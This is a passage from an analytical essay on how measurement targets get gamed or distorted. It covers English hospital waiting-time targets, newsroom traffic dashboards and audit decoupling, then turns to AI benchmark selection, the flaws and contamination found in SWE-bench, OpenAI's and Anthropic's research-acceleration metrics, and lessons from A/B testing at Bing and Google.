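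The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues tried to separate real improvement from reported improvement by comparing hospital waits in England and Scotland, which had much the same health policy until 1999. England then set a maximum wait for planned hospital admission, cut it in steps from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, and punished managers who missed it. Scotland already had a lower limit, 12 months, but didn't reduce it until 2003–04 and attached few consequences to missing it. The researchers subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English ones to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that the share of people on the English list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points relative to Scotland,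 depending on the data. The share who had waited more than a year fell by roughly 60%.

The comparison was difficult because the countries counted patients differently. Scotland's published figures left out people who had postponed treatment, those whose cases doctors considered low priority and several other groups. In December 2002 these made up 28% of everyone waiting. With them excluded, Scotland had almost nobody waiting more than a year, but under England's rules it would have missed its target. So a generous definition can be enough to produce a flattering statistic, even when managers aren't afraid.

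That study could not examine side effects, so the same team wrote another. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues used hospital records from 1997 to 2004 and found that the policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait of the slowest tenth of patients by at least about 55 days, again relative to Scotland. Their regression implies that the average English wait fell by only about four days, while the Scottish one rose by about eight. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on assuming that English waits would otherwise have risen too. That is plausible, since waits also grew in Wales and Northern Ireland, but it suggests that the policy mainly kept waits from getting longer.

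English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than expected from the Scottish trend, with no measurable harm to emergency patients. Deaths within 30 days of admission did not increase, and among heart attack patients they fell by about two percentage points relative to Scotland. Hospitals under more pressure from the target did not have higher death rates than others.

But there was some manipulation. When the share of a hospital's patients who were close to breaching the target rose by one percentage point, the hospital typically admitted about 40 more patients per quarter. It also removed 14 more from the waiting list and suspended eight more, which stopped their waiting time from counting. Some of this was probably overdue updating of the list, because people on it die, recover or get treatment elsewhere. The quality measures covered only treated patients, so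 they could not detect harm to people who had been dropped from the list.

From 2004, hospitals had to meet a four-hour target for 98% of emergency department patients. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, had no untreated country to compare with, so they used the spike in departures just before four hours. They estimated what the distribution of waiting times would have been without the target, assumed that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise similar to those they didn't, and checked this assumption against patients' recorded characteristics. The target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to order more tests and to admit patients to wards partly to meet the time limit, which raised government payments for inpatient care by roughly 5%.

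Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by 14% among the affected patients. The fall varied with how ill patients were, which determined how much waiting time they saved. It hardly varied with how crowded the wards were, which determined how many extra patients were admitted. Gruber and colleagues concluded that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, had saved the lives. The IFS, the London research institute where two of them worked, estimated that there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. A target can therefore distort medical decisions on a large scale and still do more good than harm.

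These findings are consistent with what happened to the eye patients, because a death rate is also a measure, and it doesn't count people who went blind. Bevan and Hood describe harm in particular parts of the service, while the economists estimate averages over millions of admissions, so they can both be right. A manager who looked only at the averages would have no reason to investigate the eye clinic.

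### Who has to act on the number

Hospital managers mostly decided for themselves how to pass the pressure on to doctors and nurses. Two studies of newsrooms show this step more closely because the newsrooms used the same product, a dashboard from the American company Chartbeat that displays how many people are reading each article at that moment. Between 2011 and 2015, the sociologist Angèle Christin observed and interviewed journalists at two news websites that used it, one in New York and one in Paris. *Metrics at Work* (2020) gives them the pseudonyms TheNotebook and LaPlace.

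At TheNotebook, editors followed the traffic closely and used it to change headlines and rearrange the home page. Staff writers mostly ignored the numbers, which were the editors' job to watch, and cared more about what their colleagues thought. At LaPlace, nobody was clearly responsible for watching traffic. Editors criticised chasing clicks but still worried about the figures, while writers kept checking their own numbers and took them personally. Christin links this partly to French journalists' idea of their public role. They believed a popular article had reached the citizens it addressed, so they could take a low figure as a sign that their work didn't matter.

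Writers at the American site were less anxious, even though it was the more openly commercial of the two. Its clear hierarchy seems to have protected them, since a few people dealt with the metric and everyone else got on with their work.

Caitlin Petre, who also studies journalism, did fieldwork for *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021) at Chartbeat and two of its customers, the *New York Times* and Gawker Media. At the time, editors at the *Times* could see the traffic data, but most reporters could not. Editors used it informally, often to support decisions they had already made. Gawker, a network of gossip and technology blogs, displayed the figures on large screens, ranked its writers by them and linked bonuses to growth in readership. Writers there talked about traffic as a game or an addiction. Chartbeat had reason to encourage this, because newsrooms would keep paying only if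 journalists liked looking at the dashboard.

Neither comparison can isolate the effect of authority, because Gawker and the *Times* differed in much more than their use of Chartbeat, as did the Paris and New York websites. Gawker's bonuses alone might explain most of its difference from the *Times*. Still, the studies suggest that a dashboard's effect varies between newsrooms, so it would be useful to ask who can see it, whose pay depends on it and who can overrule it.

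### Passing an audit without changing the work

Many organisations change very little when they are measured. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, explained how in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to universities, hospitals and local government. Auditors can seldom judge the work itself, because they can't sit through every lecture or watch every operation. Instead, they check whether an organisation has a system for controlling quality, with written procedures and records of whether staff followed them. A university can satisfy them by keeping good records of how it reviews its teaching, regardless of how good the teaching is.

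Power calls this decoupling, meaning that a small office learns to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, his contrasting term, people adopt the auditors' categories and reorganise their work to be easy to check. The career advisers who spent their days chasing graduates had experienced something like colonisation. An English hospital came closer to decoupling when it brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring waiting times, then went back to normal.

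Power argues mostly from examples and doesn't estimate how often either happens. But a study that Bevan and Hood cite fits his argument well, since it found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care. Decoupling may protect good work from a bad measure, but it leaves managers and the public believing they have information when they don't.

### When distortion was large or small

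The waiting-time targets did the most good where they measured something close to what people wanted for its own sake. Patients want to wait less, and waiting is dangerous for some of them. Few students benefit from a higher median test score among their classmates, except through the school's ranking. AI companies use both kinds of measure: thorough coding tests are more like waiting times, and thumbs-up clicks are more like test scores.

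Who recorded the number also mattered. Ambulance services timed their own responses, and law schools reported their own employment figures. Hospitals had much less influence over death records, so those records were a better check on whether the targets had done harm. AI developers run many of their own tests and choose which results to publish, so they plausibly have similar opportunities to produce flattering figures. A separate evaluation team inside a company could provide a check like the death records if the people who train the model don't see the team's tests or control its budget, but outsiders rarely know whether those conditions are met.

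Law schools have no natural point at which to stop competing on a ranking, because only one can be first. Every hospital in England could meet a six-month limit and then turn to something else. Leaderboards put AI developers in the law schools' position, while a threshold that a model must pass before release is more like the hospitals' limit. A fixed threshold can encourage institutions to do just enough to meet it. Some of those ambulance services aimed for 75% and not much more, and allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns to get there. Propper and her colleagues found no such crowding below the limit for planned admissions, probably because the limit fell every year.

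The hospitals also had time and money. The government announced its limits years in advance and increased health spending while it lowered them. Propper and colleagues suggest that this let hospitals reorganise their work and made quick fixes less appealing, and that staff made an extra effort because nearly everyone agreed that waits were too long. AI companies have plenty of money, but they release models several times a year, and a team with six weeks to raise a score has less reason to look for a slow, genuine improvement. How far staff agree on what most needs improving probably varies a great deal between companies, and even between teams.

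Pay and authority are the hardest conditions to judge from outside. Few scholars have had the access to a large AI company that Christin and Petre had to newsrooms, so it is unclear whether most AI researchers resemble the writers at TheNotebook, who could leave the traffic figures to their editors, or those at Gawker, whose bonuses depended on traffic. Both arrangements could exist in the same company, with a product team paid for growth and a research team that rarely looks at the dashboard.

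All these studies also involve people who could refuse to game the measures. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice reported failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and stopped operating before anyone ordered it to. They worry that people working under targets gradually learn that honesty counts against them, but in the studies they cite, most organisations were not caught gaming. In reinforcement learning, a program scores far more answers than any employee could read. Staff can still object to the reward signal before training or to the candidate model after it. We can't tell from the field studies whether that is enough to replace the restraint that doctors, deans and reporters exercised while they worked.

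## How AI developers choose benchmarks

Benchmarks are easier to trace than most internal metrics, because researchers have debated them publicly for decades and some developers publish why they chose particular ones. Developers mostly pick tests their rivals already report, so their choices partly reflect what the research field rewarded years earlier.

### How benchmarks came to organise the field

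*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark for prediction as having tasks, a scoring rule, separate training and test examples, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, for example, ranks models by how accurately they recognise handwritten digits in images they were not trained on. The American military research agency DARPA had the money and authority to make this arrangement the norm in AI. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a long history of collaboration, standardisation and competition. In the 1980s, a government-led project called the Common Task Framework made scores on shared data a legitimate sign of technical progress. Orr and Kang say the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, later strengthened benchmarking as a competitive goal.

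*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, uses interviews and computational analysis to study what AI research gained and lost by adopting benchmarks. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers mostly judged progress by peer review and agreement about theory. After funding collapsed, the American government pushed them towards measurable gains on tasks of military or commercial interest. Newcomers could then see what counted as a contribution, and funders could see whether they were getting results. But Koch and Peterson argue that when prestige depends on record accuracy, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods" (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). They partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several rivals to deep learning after about 2014, because deep learning models scored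 reliably higher with more data and computing power.

Those rivals may also have declined because deep learning worked better. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* defends benchmarks, saying they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supported real improvements for nearly a decade despite intense competition. Both accounts could be right, because a benchmark can rank existing methods well and still discourage people from pursuing a method that would score poorly for five years before overtaking the others. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without benchmarks to find out whether the field missed such a method.

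*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), also by Koch, with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, counted how often papers used each dataset. Between 2015 and 2020, research in most areas became concentrated on fewer datasets, although language research was an exception. Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. The counts don't show whether a dataset is popular because it is good or because everybody else uses it. But leaving out the usual benchmark makes a model harder to compare with others, so a developer has reason to report the score even if its staff think the test is poor.

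### What practitioners do with the scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who used benchmarks or had decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewees included doctoral students, a chief technology officer, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

In research, a higher score was often success in itself. One team leader said that an academic paper would not get published if it failed to beat the benchmark. Product staff used scores mainly to rule models out. When a score dropped, engineers looked for a mistake, and a research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good score rarely decided whether a model launched. One software developer had never seen anybody launch a model, or decide not to, because of a benchmark, and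 a research scientist got nervous when colleagues proposed basing that decision on one. If this is common, many benchmarks work like guardrail metrics inside companies, however prominently the companies advertise the scores.

The same research scientist described late nights when a model had scored worse than expected and the team tried to "slip in another checkpoint" before the release. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so a replacement with a higher score may be a better model or may have scored higher by chance.

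Many interviewees distrusted the public tests. The software developer called the questions in MMLU "awful" and said some of the answers were wrong. Several people had built their own tests, including the research scientist, whose company had a safety policy that no public benchmark matched. The chief technology officer's company checked its models by hand because the improvements it needed were too subtle for automatic scoring to detect. People were happier with benchmarks in speech recognition, where the usual measure, the rate of wrongly transcribed words, is close to what customers care about.

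Hardy and colleagues list these people's jobs but not their employers, so it is unclear how many, if any, worked on a leading model. They found some participants through recommendations and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about benchmarks. Lambert's conversations with people who train model behaviour came closer to covering the largest companies, but they were informal. Systematic interviews with the staff who choose metrics at those companies would be very useful.

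### Tests for steering and tests held back

The Allen Institute for AI has published its procedure in much more detail. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's researchers post-trained a family of open models. They began with the skills they wanted the models to have, including knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, following instructions and safety. For most of these skills, they chose some benchmarks to guide development and others that they didn't use until they had settled on a training recipe. For maths, they used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, during development, and held back a test from the AI company DeepMind. For knowledge, the benchmarks they used during development included MMLU, and they held back a harder version called MMLU-Pro.

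During development, the team used IFEval to measure how well the models followed instructions. IFEval uses about 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and part of the reinforcement learning rewarded the models for obeying the same kinds. The models did much worse on a new, held-back test that the researchers wrote with 52 other constraints. The models had become better at IFEval's instructions than at following instructions in general, and the team would have missed this if it had only the IFEval score.

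Ettinger and colleagues divided their tests in a similar way for Olmo 3. To judge the model before post-training, they tracked its results on about 40 tasks, grouped into areas such as maths, code and science questions so that one erratic task could not decide a comparison. They held back four more tasks, including MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. But the institute had already used BIG-Bench Hard to guide the development of Tülu 3 a year earlier. Holding back a test prevents a team from tuning the current model to it, but the team still has what it learned from earlier models and may reuse some of their data and methods.

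Hugging Face's engineers needed tests that were informative about a small model after a short trial run. *The Smol Training Playbook* recommends tests on which scores rise steadily during training, differ little between runs that vary only by chance, and are better than random guessing early on. A method that scores higher than another early in training should still score higher later.

The format of a test can determine whether it qualifies. A small model mostly guesses at questions with four lettered options because it has not yet learned to answer with a letter. The same model often does better than chance on the same questions if engineers compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each option. Hugging Face used the text format in its small trials and the lettered format later in training. Two developers can therefore both report using MMLU to guide development even though their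 measurements were rather different.

### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned rules of thumb like Hugging Face's into a number. They trained or collected hundreds of models and scored them on 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they defined the signal as the spread between different models of similar size, and the noise as the fluctuation between the last few checkpoints of a single model:

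signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last checkpoints / average score of those checkpoints

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

In the invented example below, a team trains four small models on different data and scores them on two tests.

| | Knowledge test | Maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores of the four models (%) | 40, 42, 44, 46 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 |
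| Signal | 6 / 43 = 0.14 | 0.6 / 2.3 = 0.26 |
| Last five checkpoints of one model (%) | 43.0, 43.4, 42.8, 43.2, 42.6 | 2.3, 2.7, 1.9, 2.5, 2.1 |
| Noise | 0.32 / 43 = 0.007 | 0.32 / 2.3 = 0.14 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 19 | 1.9 |

The maths test has the larger signal, because its scores are far apart relative to their average. But a single model's checkpoints score anywhere from 1.9% to 2.7%, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst of the four models. If the team used this test to choose its training data, the choice would depend mostly on luck.

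Real benchmarks differ about as much. To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio matters for decisions, Heineman and colleagues used the *DataDecide* models, which come in several sizes for each of 25 training datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models ranked the two in the same order as the one-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the share of pairs ranked in the same order had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share well.

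The table below shows some of their results. The ratios are for one-billion-parameter models, and the percentages show how often 150-million-parameter models ranked a pair correctly. The last two columns replace the ordinary score with the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, the measure Ettinger and colleagues used in their small trials.

| Benchmark | Ratio, ordinary score | Pairs ranked correctly | Ratio, probability | Pairs ranked correctly |
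|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 27.9 | 68% | 61.8 | 85% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |

With ordinary scoring, a team that used GSM8K to choose between two datasets would have done slightly worse than by tossing a coin. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a good decision either. TriviaQA has the highest ratio in the second column, but the small models got nearly a third of its pairs wrong.

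The probability measure appears to be a large improvement, especially for maths, but the formula for a correct ranking uses this measure for both the small and the large models. The 90% for competition maths therefore means that a small model can usually predict which larger model will assign a higher probability to the reference solutions. It is less clear that this larger model will solve more problems. A model that solves a problem by an unusual but valid method could get a poor score, because the measure is based only on the reference solution.

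Averaging scores over several checkpoints is a less expensive way to reduce noise in benchmark results. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both small and large models, the average of all 30 benchmarks ranked 71.3% of pairs correctly, up from 68.9%. They also found that a one-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints. A team could gain part of that range by picking a high-scoring checkpoint just before a release, without improving the model, although a larger model's score might fluctuate less.

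### What drops off the dashboard

Choosing benchmarks by these rules makes sense for comparing two small models, but it also determines which abilities the team tracks. Suppose a team compares two data recipes, and its small models score 44% and 43% on the knowledge test and about 2% each on the maths test. The team drops the maths test as too noisy and chooses the first recipe. A full-size model trained on that recipe might score 70% on knowledge and 50% on maths, while one trained on the second might score 69% and 60%. The team would then have given up ten points in maths for one in knowledge, and its small-scale trial could not have shown this.

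The same thing can happen to a quality that raters find hard to score consistently. The probability measure helps when a question has a reference answer, as most maths and coding problems do. It helps much less with advice about a difficult decision, where many good answers exist and a model may need to disagree with the user. A developer that relied on signal-to-noise ratios alone would therefore favour abilities that appear early and can be tested with short, checkable answers.

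Filtering can also remove subjects within a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues found that using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a better ratio than using the whole test and raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 2.6 percentage points. A team that adopted the shorter version would stop measuring performance on the other 41 subjects. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is only modest evidence. A low ratio could also mean that small models haven't learned the subject yet, or that the datasets in the experiment taught it equally well.

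Developers know about the problem and have partial solutions. Hugging Face added maths and coding tests when it moved to trials with a three-billion-parameter model, and Ettinger and colleagues used one set of tests for small experiments and a broader set for large models. But these checks come later, when the data is harder to change. A team that discovers poor maths results near the end of training can add more maths to the last stage, but it probably won't repeat the first two months.

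### When a benchmark wears out

Developers can also drop a benchmark because models have become too good at it, or only appear to have. OpenAI has documented one such case unusually well. SWE-bench, published in 2023, gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source software projects and asks it to change the code. The model never sees the tests that decide whether its change is correct. Many of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the new version with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities that used software skill as one sign of how autonomously a model could act. Other developers soon reported their models' scores on it too, so the same benchmark was used for research, safety assessment and publicity.

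In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and staff wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. They examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed. In others, the tests covered features that the instructions left out.

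Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The problems come from public code, which many developers train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one solution when given only the problem's ID number.

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a 500-problem test, these account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top score had gained in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses. The 138 problems were also the hardest for o3, so the other 362 probably contain fewer flaws. Still, a gain of a few points had clearly become poor evidence that one model was better at programming than another.

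OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and a group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. If the lower count is right, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3%, which is 587 tasks, must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. Other tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two.

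The replacement shared a weakness with the original. Its tasks also came from the history of real software projects, where programmers discuss a change at length and write tests for that particular change. OpenAI did not recommend another replacement and asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers would write specifically to test models.

A company that can retire a benchmark could drop one just after a rival takes the lead. OpenAI's account contains no sign of this, and the company published enough examples for others to check its reasoning. But its first audit started from problems that a model had failed, so the audit was more likely to find tests that made scores too low than too high. The separate search for memorised answers only partly corrected this imbalance.

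OpenAI has replaced other tests simply because models were scoring close to the maximum. In a system card, OpenAI describes building harder "Production Benchmarks" around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Comparisons between those models and a new one may also be misleading. If an old and a new model each mishandled 1% of all conversations, but different ones, the new model would look far better on a test made from the old model's failures, even though users would encounter just as many mistakes.

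### From exam questions to paid work

OpenAI also wanted a measure closer to what customers pay for. It had already built SWE-Lancer from paid freelance programming jobs, and it calls GDPval, a test of professional work, the next step. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The main score is the model's win rate, or how often reviewers prefer its work to a professional's. When models start to win too often, OpenAI can continue measuring by comparing them with a stronger model instead of a professional.

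GDPval selects occupations largely by their total earnings, so work counts as important if employers spend a lot on it. That may suit a company that sells software to employers. The benchmark leaves out unpaid care and most manual work, and it favours tasks that a person can complete alone and deliver as a file.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain-text tasks but 45% to 48% with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The plain-text tasks may be harder, or attractive layout may influence the reviewers. Either way, OpenAI could have changed the model's overall score considerably by choosing a different mix of file types.

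Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares GDPval with two other benchmarks of paid work and finds it the closest to saturation, meaning that models score near the maximum. It also considers GDPval's realism limited, because the instructions are complete and the model has no disorganised files to search. Top scores at the time were below 5% on one of the other benchmarks, which consists of multimedia projects that take people several days. Depending on which benchmark it chose, a company could therefore have truthfully reported that models were close to experts at paid work or that they could do hardly any of it.

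### OpenAI's measure of its own research

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported measures based on its researchers' actual work instead of invented tasks: how much they use AI agents, how they spend their time, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. Its best-known figure is the share of delegated research tasks that agents finish without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), this share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

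New research tasks arise every day, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But researchers decide which tasks to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix changed during the year. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. If both rates had stayed the same all year, and researchers had delegated only the coding tasks in March but 40% checks and 60% coding tasks in October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 47%.

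The real change in the mix of tasks was probably much smaller, and better agents very likely explain a good part of the rise. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to publish success rates for the same kinds of task in both months, or recalculate October's figure using March's mix.

The definition of success matters just as much. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts in an earlier report, from September, left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, the success rate is 57% without the uncertain ones and 40% with them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

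Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. By its definition, Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while a person supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the figure could change if Claude rated the same work differently. OpenAI's 46% measures something else, so the larger number doesn't mean that OpenAI is ahead.

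These figures are informative as long as researchers give agents whatever work is most useful. If managers set targets for these figures, a research team could raise its success rate by giving agents easier work. Lines of code would be even easier to raise, because an agent can write a long program where a short one would do.

### From open developers to closed ones

The Allen Institute and Hugging Face provide good evidence about difficulties that any developer is likely to face. Small trial models can't show abilities they haven't learned yet, and their scores fluctuate during training. Closed companies also run small trials, so they probably encounter the same bias towards abilities that appear early. They can run larger trial models, which should make more abilities visible before the main training run, but their final models are also larger and have abilities that appear later still.

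Open procedures are much weaker evidence of how a commercial developer weighs one measure against another. The Olmo team has no subscribers to keep, while OpenAI can build tests from the failures of a product in daily use and pay professionals to write private tasks. If OpenAI's product staff resemble the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed, they give these internal tests more weight than public scores. The benchmarks in a launch announcement may then be poor evidence of which measures the company relied on during development.

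Written procedures also tend to be tidier than the work they describe. Ettinger and colleagues can list the tests they held back, but that doesn't show readers how often someone simply decided that a disappointing model felt wrong.

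## What online services learned about choosing metrics for live experiments

Benchmark scores don't measure how people react to a model, so AI companies also run A/B tests on their users. They adopted the practice from search engines and social networks, which have run such tests for about two decades and have published some of their mistakes. Several of those mistakes came from choosing a metric that can go up when the product gets worse.

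### One criterion, fixed in advance

Dozens of metrics can change at once in an A/B test, and a team that wants to launch its idea can often find one that went up. Suppose a change has no effect, and the team checks 20 independent metrics, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Half of false alarms look like improvements, so the chance of at least one significant "improvement" is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

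The usual protection is to choose an overall evaluation criterion before the test, which is the measure that decides whether a change launches. It can be a single metric or a weighted combination of several. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an easy case from Microsoft, where they worked. A property website earned a fee whenever a visitor clicked through to a partner site from its "Find a home" box. The team tested six designs, with average revenue per user as the criterion, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10%. Without a test, the team might well have picked another design, since only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve.

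Most companies have several objectives, which staff apply at different times. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, compared their experience. It distinguishes four levels of objectives.

| Objective | What staff use it for | Typical metrics |
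|---|---|---|
| Topline | Setting goals for a team or the whole company | Daily users, revenue |
| Holdback | Comparing 6 to 12 months of new features with a group of users who didn't get them | Change in daily users |
| Launch | Deciding after one or two weeks whether to release a change | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function | Ranking individual items | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

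At a chatbot company, the north-star metric would be at the top and the reward signal at the bottom. A change can look good at one level and bad at another, and companies decide whether to launch it long before they have the holdback results.

### The fault at Bing

Executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had two main long-term goals, which were to gain a larger share of all searches and to earn more revenue per search. Then a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now compared well with the results. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

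To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is useless for comparing two versions, because the experimenters decide how many users get each one. Queries per session is ambiguous, because more queries may mean that people can't find what they want, while fewer may mean that they found it quickly or gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which depends on whether people choose to come back. Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of Bing's criterion because "satisfied users will come more".

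The invented monthly figures below show the difference.

| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Faulty results, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Faulty results, after users lose patience | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| Better results, after users notice | 11 | 1.7 | 18.7 |

A team that counted queries would launch the faulty version, which starts 10% ahead, and reject the better one, which ends up 6.5% behind. If it counted sessions instead, it would avoid both mistakes, provided it waited long enough. In a short test it would see no difference between the normal and faulty results, so it might miss the fault, but it wouldn't mistake the fault for an improvement.

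Bing could still try to raise revenue as long as sessions per user didn't fall, so sessions per user served as a guardrail for revenue as well as a goal. The weak point is the assumption that satisfied users come back, which Kohavi and colleagues treat as common sense and don't test.

### Fast metrics and slow ones

Return visits are hard to use in a short test because most changes barely affect them. A company needs about four million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 50.1% in the share of users who return the next week. If the same change raises the share who click on something from 50% to 51%, 40,000 users per group are enough. Running the test longer doesn't always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, longer experiments didn't produce more precise results.

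Teams therefore prefer metrics that move quickly, but these can improve while long-term results get worse. Amazon once kept pop-up ads for months because they had raised revenue in A/B tests, and removed them only when staff could show that the ads were hurting customer satisfaction and long-term revenue.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how researchers at Google measured changes in people's response to search ads over months. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which the researchers call ads blindness. To detect it, they showed one group of users a different selection of ads for about three months, then showed everyone the same ads again. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what users had learned. The researchers also developed a way to track this learning as it happened,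 by comparing people who had seen the new ads for weeks with a fresh random group who saw them for only one day.

Users' willingness to click approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve. To see what this can do to a test, imagine a search page with two ads, each of which gets clicks from 5% of searches, for a total of 10 clicks per 100 searches. The company tries a third ad. The click rate per ad first drops to 4.5% and then declines as users learn to look past the ads:

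click rate after t days = 3.2% + 1.3% × e^(−t/30).

On the first day with the added ad, the page gets 13.5 clicks per 100 searches, up 35% from the original 10. After two weeks, when many companies would decide whether to keep the ad, it still gets 12. The rate falls below 10 after about 68 days and eventually settles at 9.6, so a company that kept the ad because of the two-week result would end up with fewer clicks than it had before.

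Google acted on its own version of this result by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Their paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that the change in behaviour was driven by the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on. The researchers could then use measures of ad quality to predict the long-term effect without waiting three months each time. However, they had few studies to build this model from, and the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the ads.

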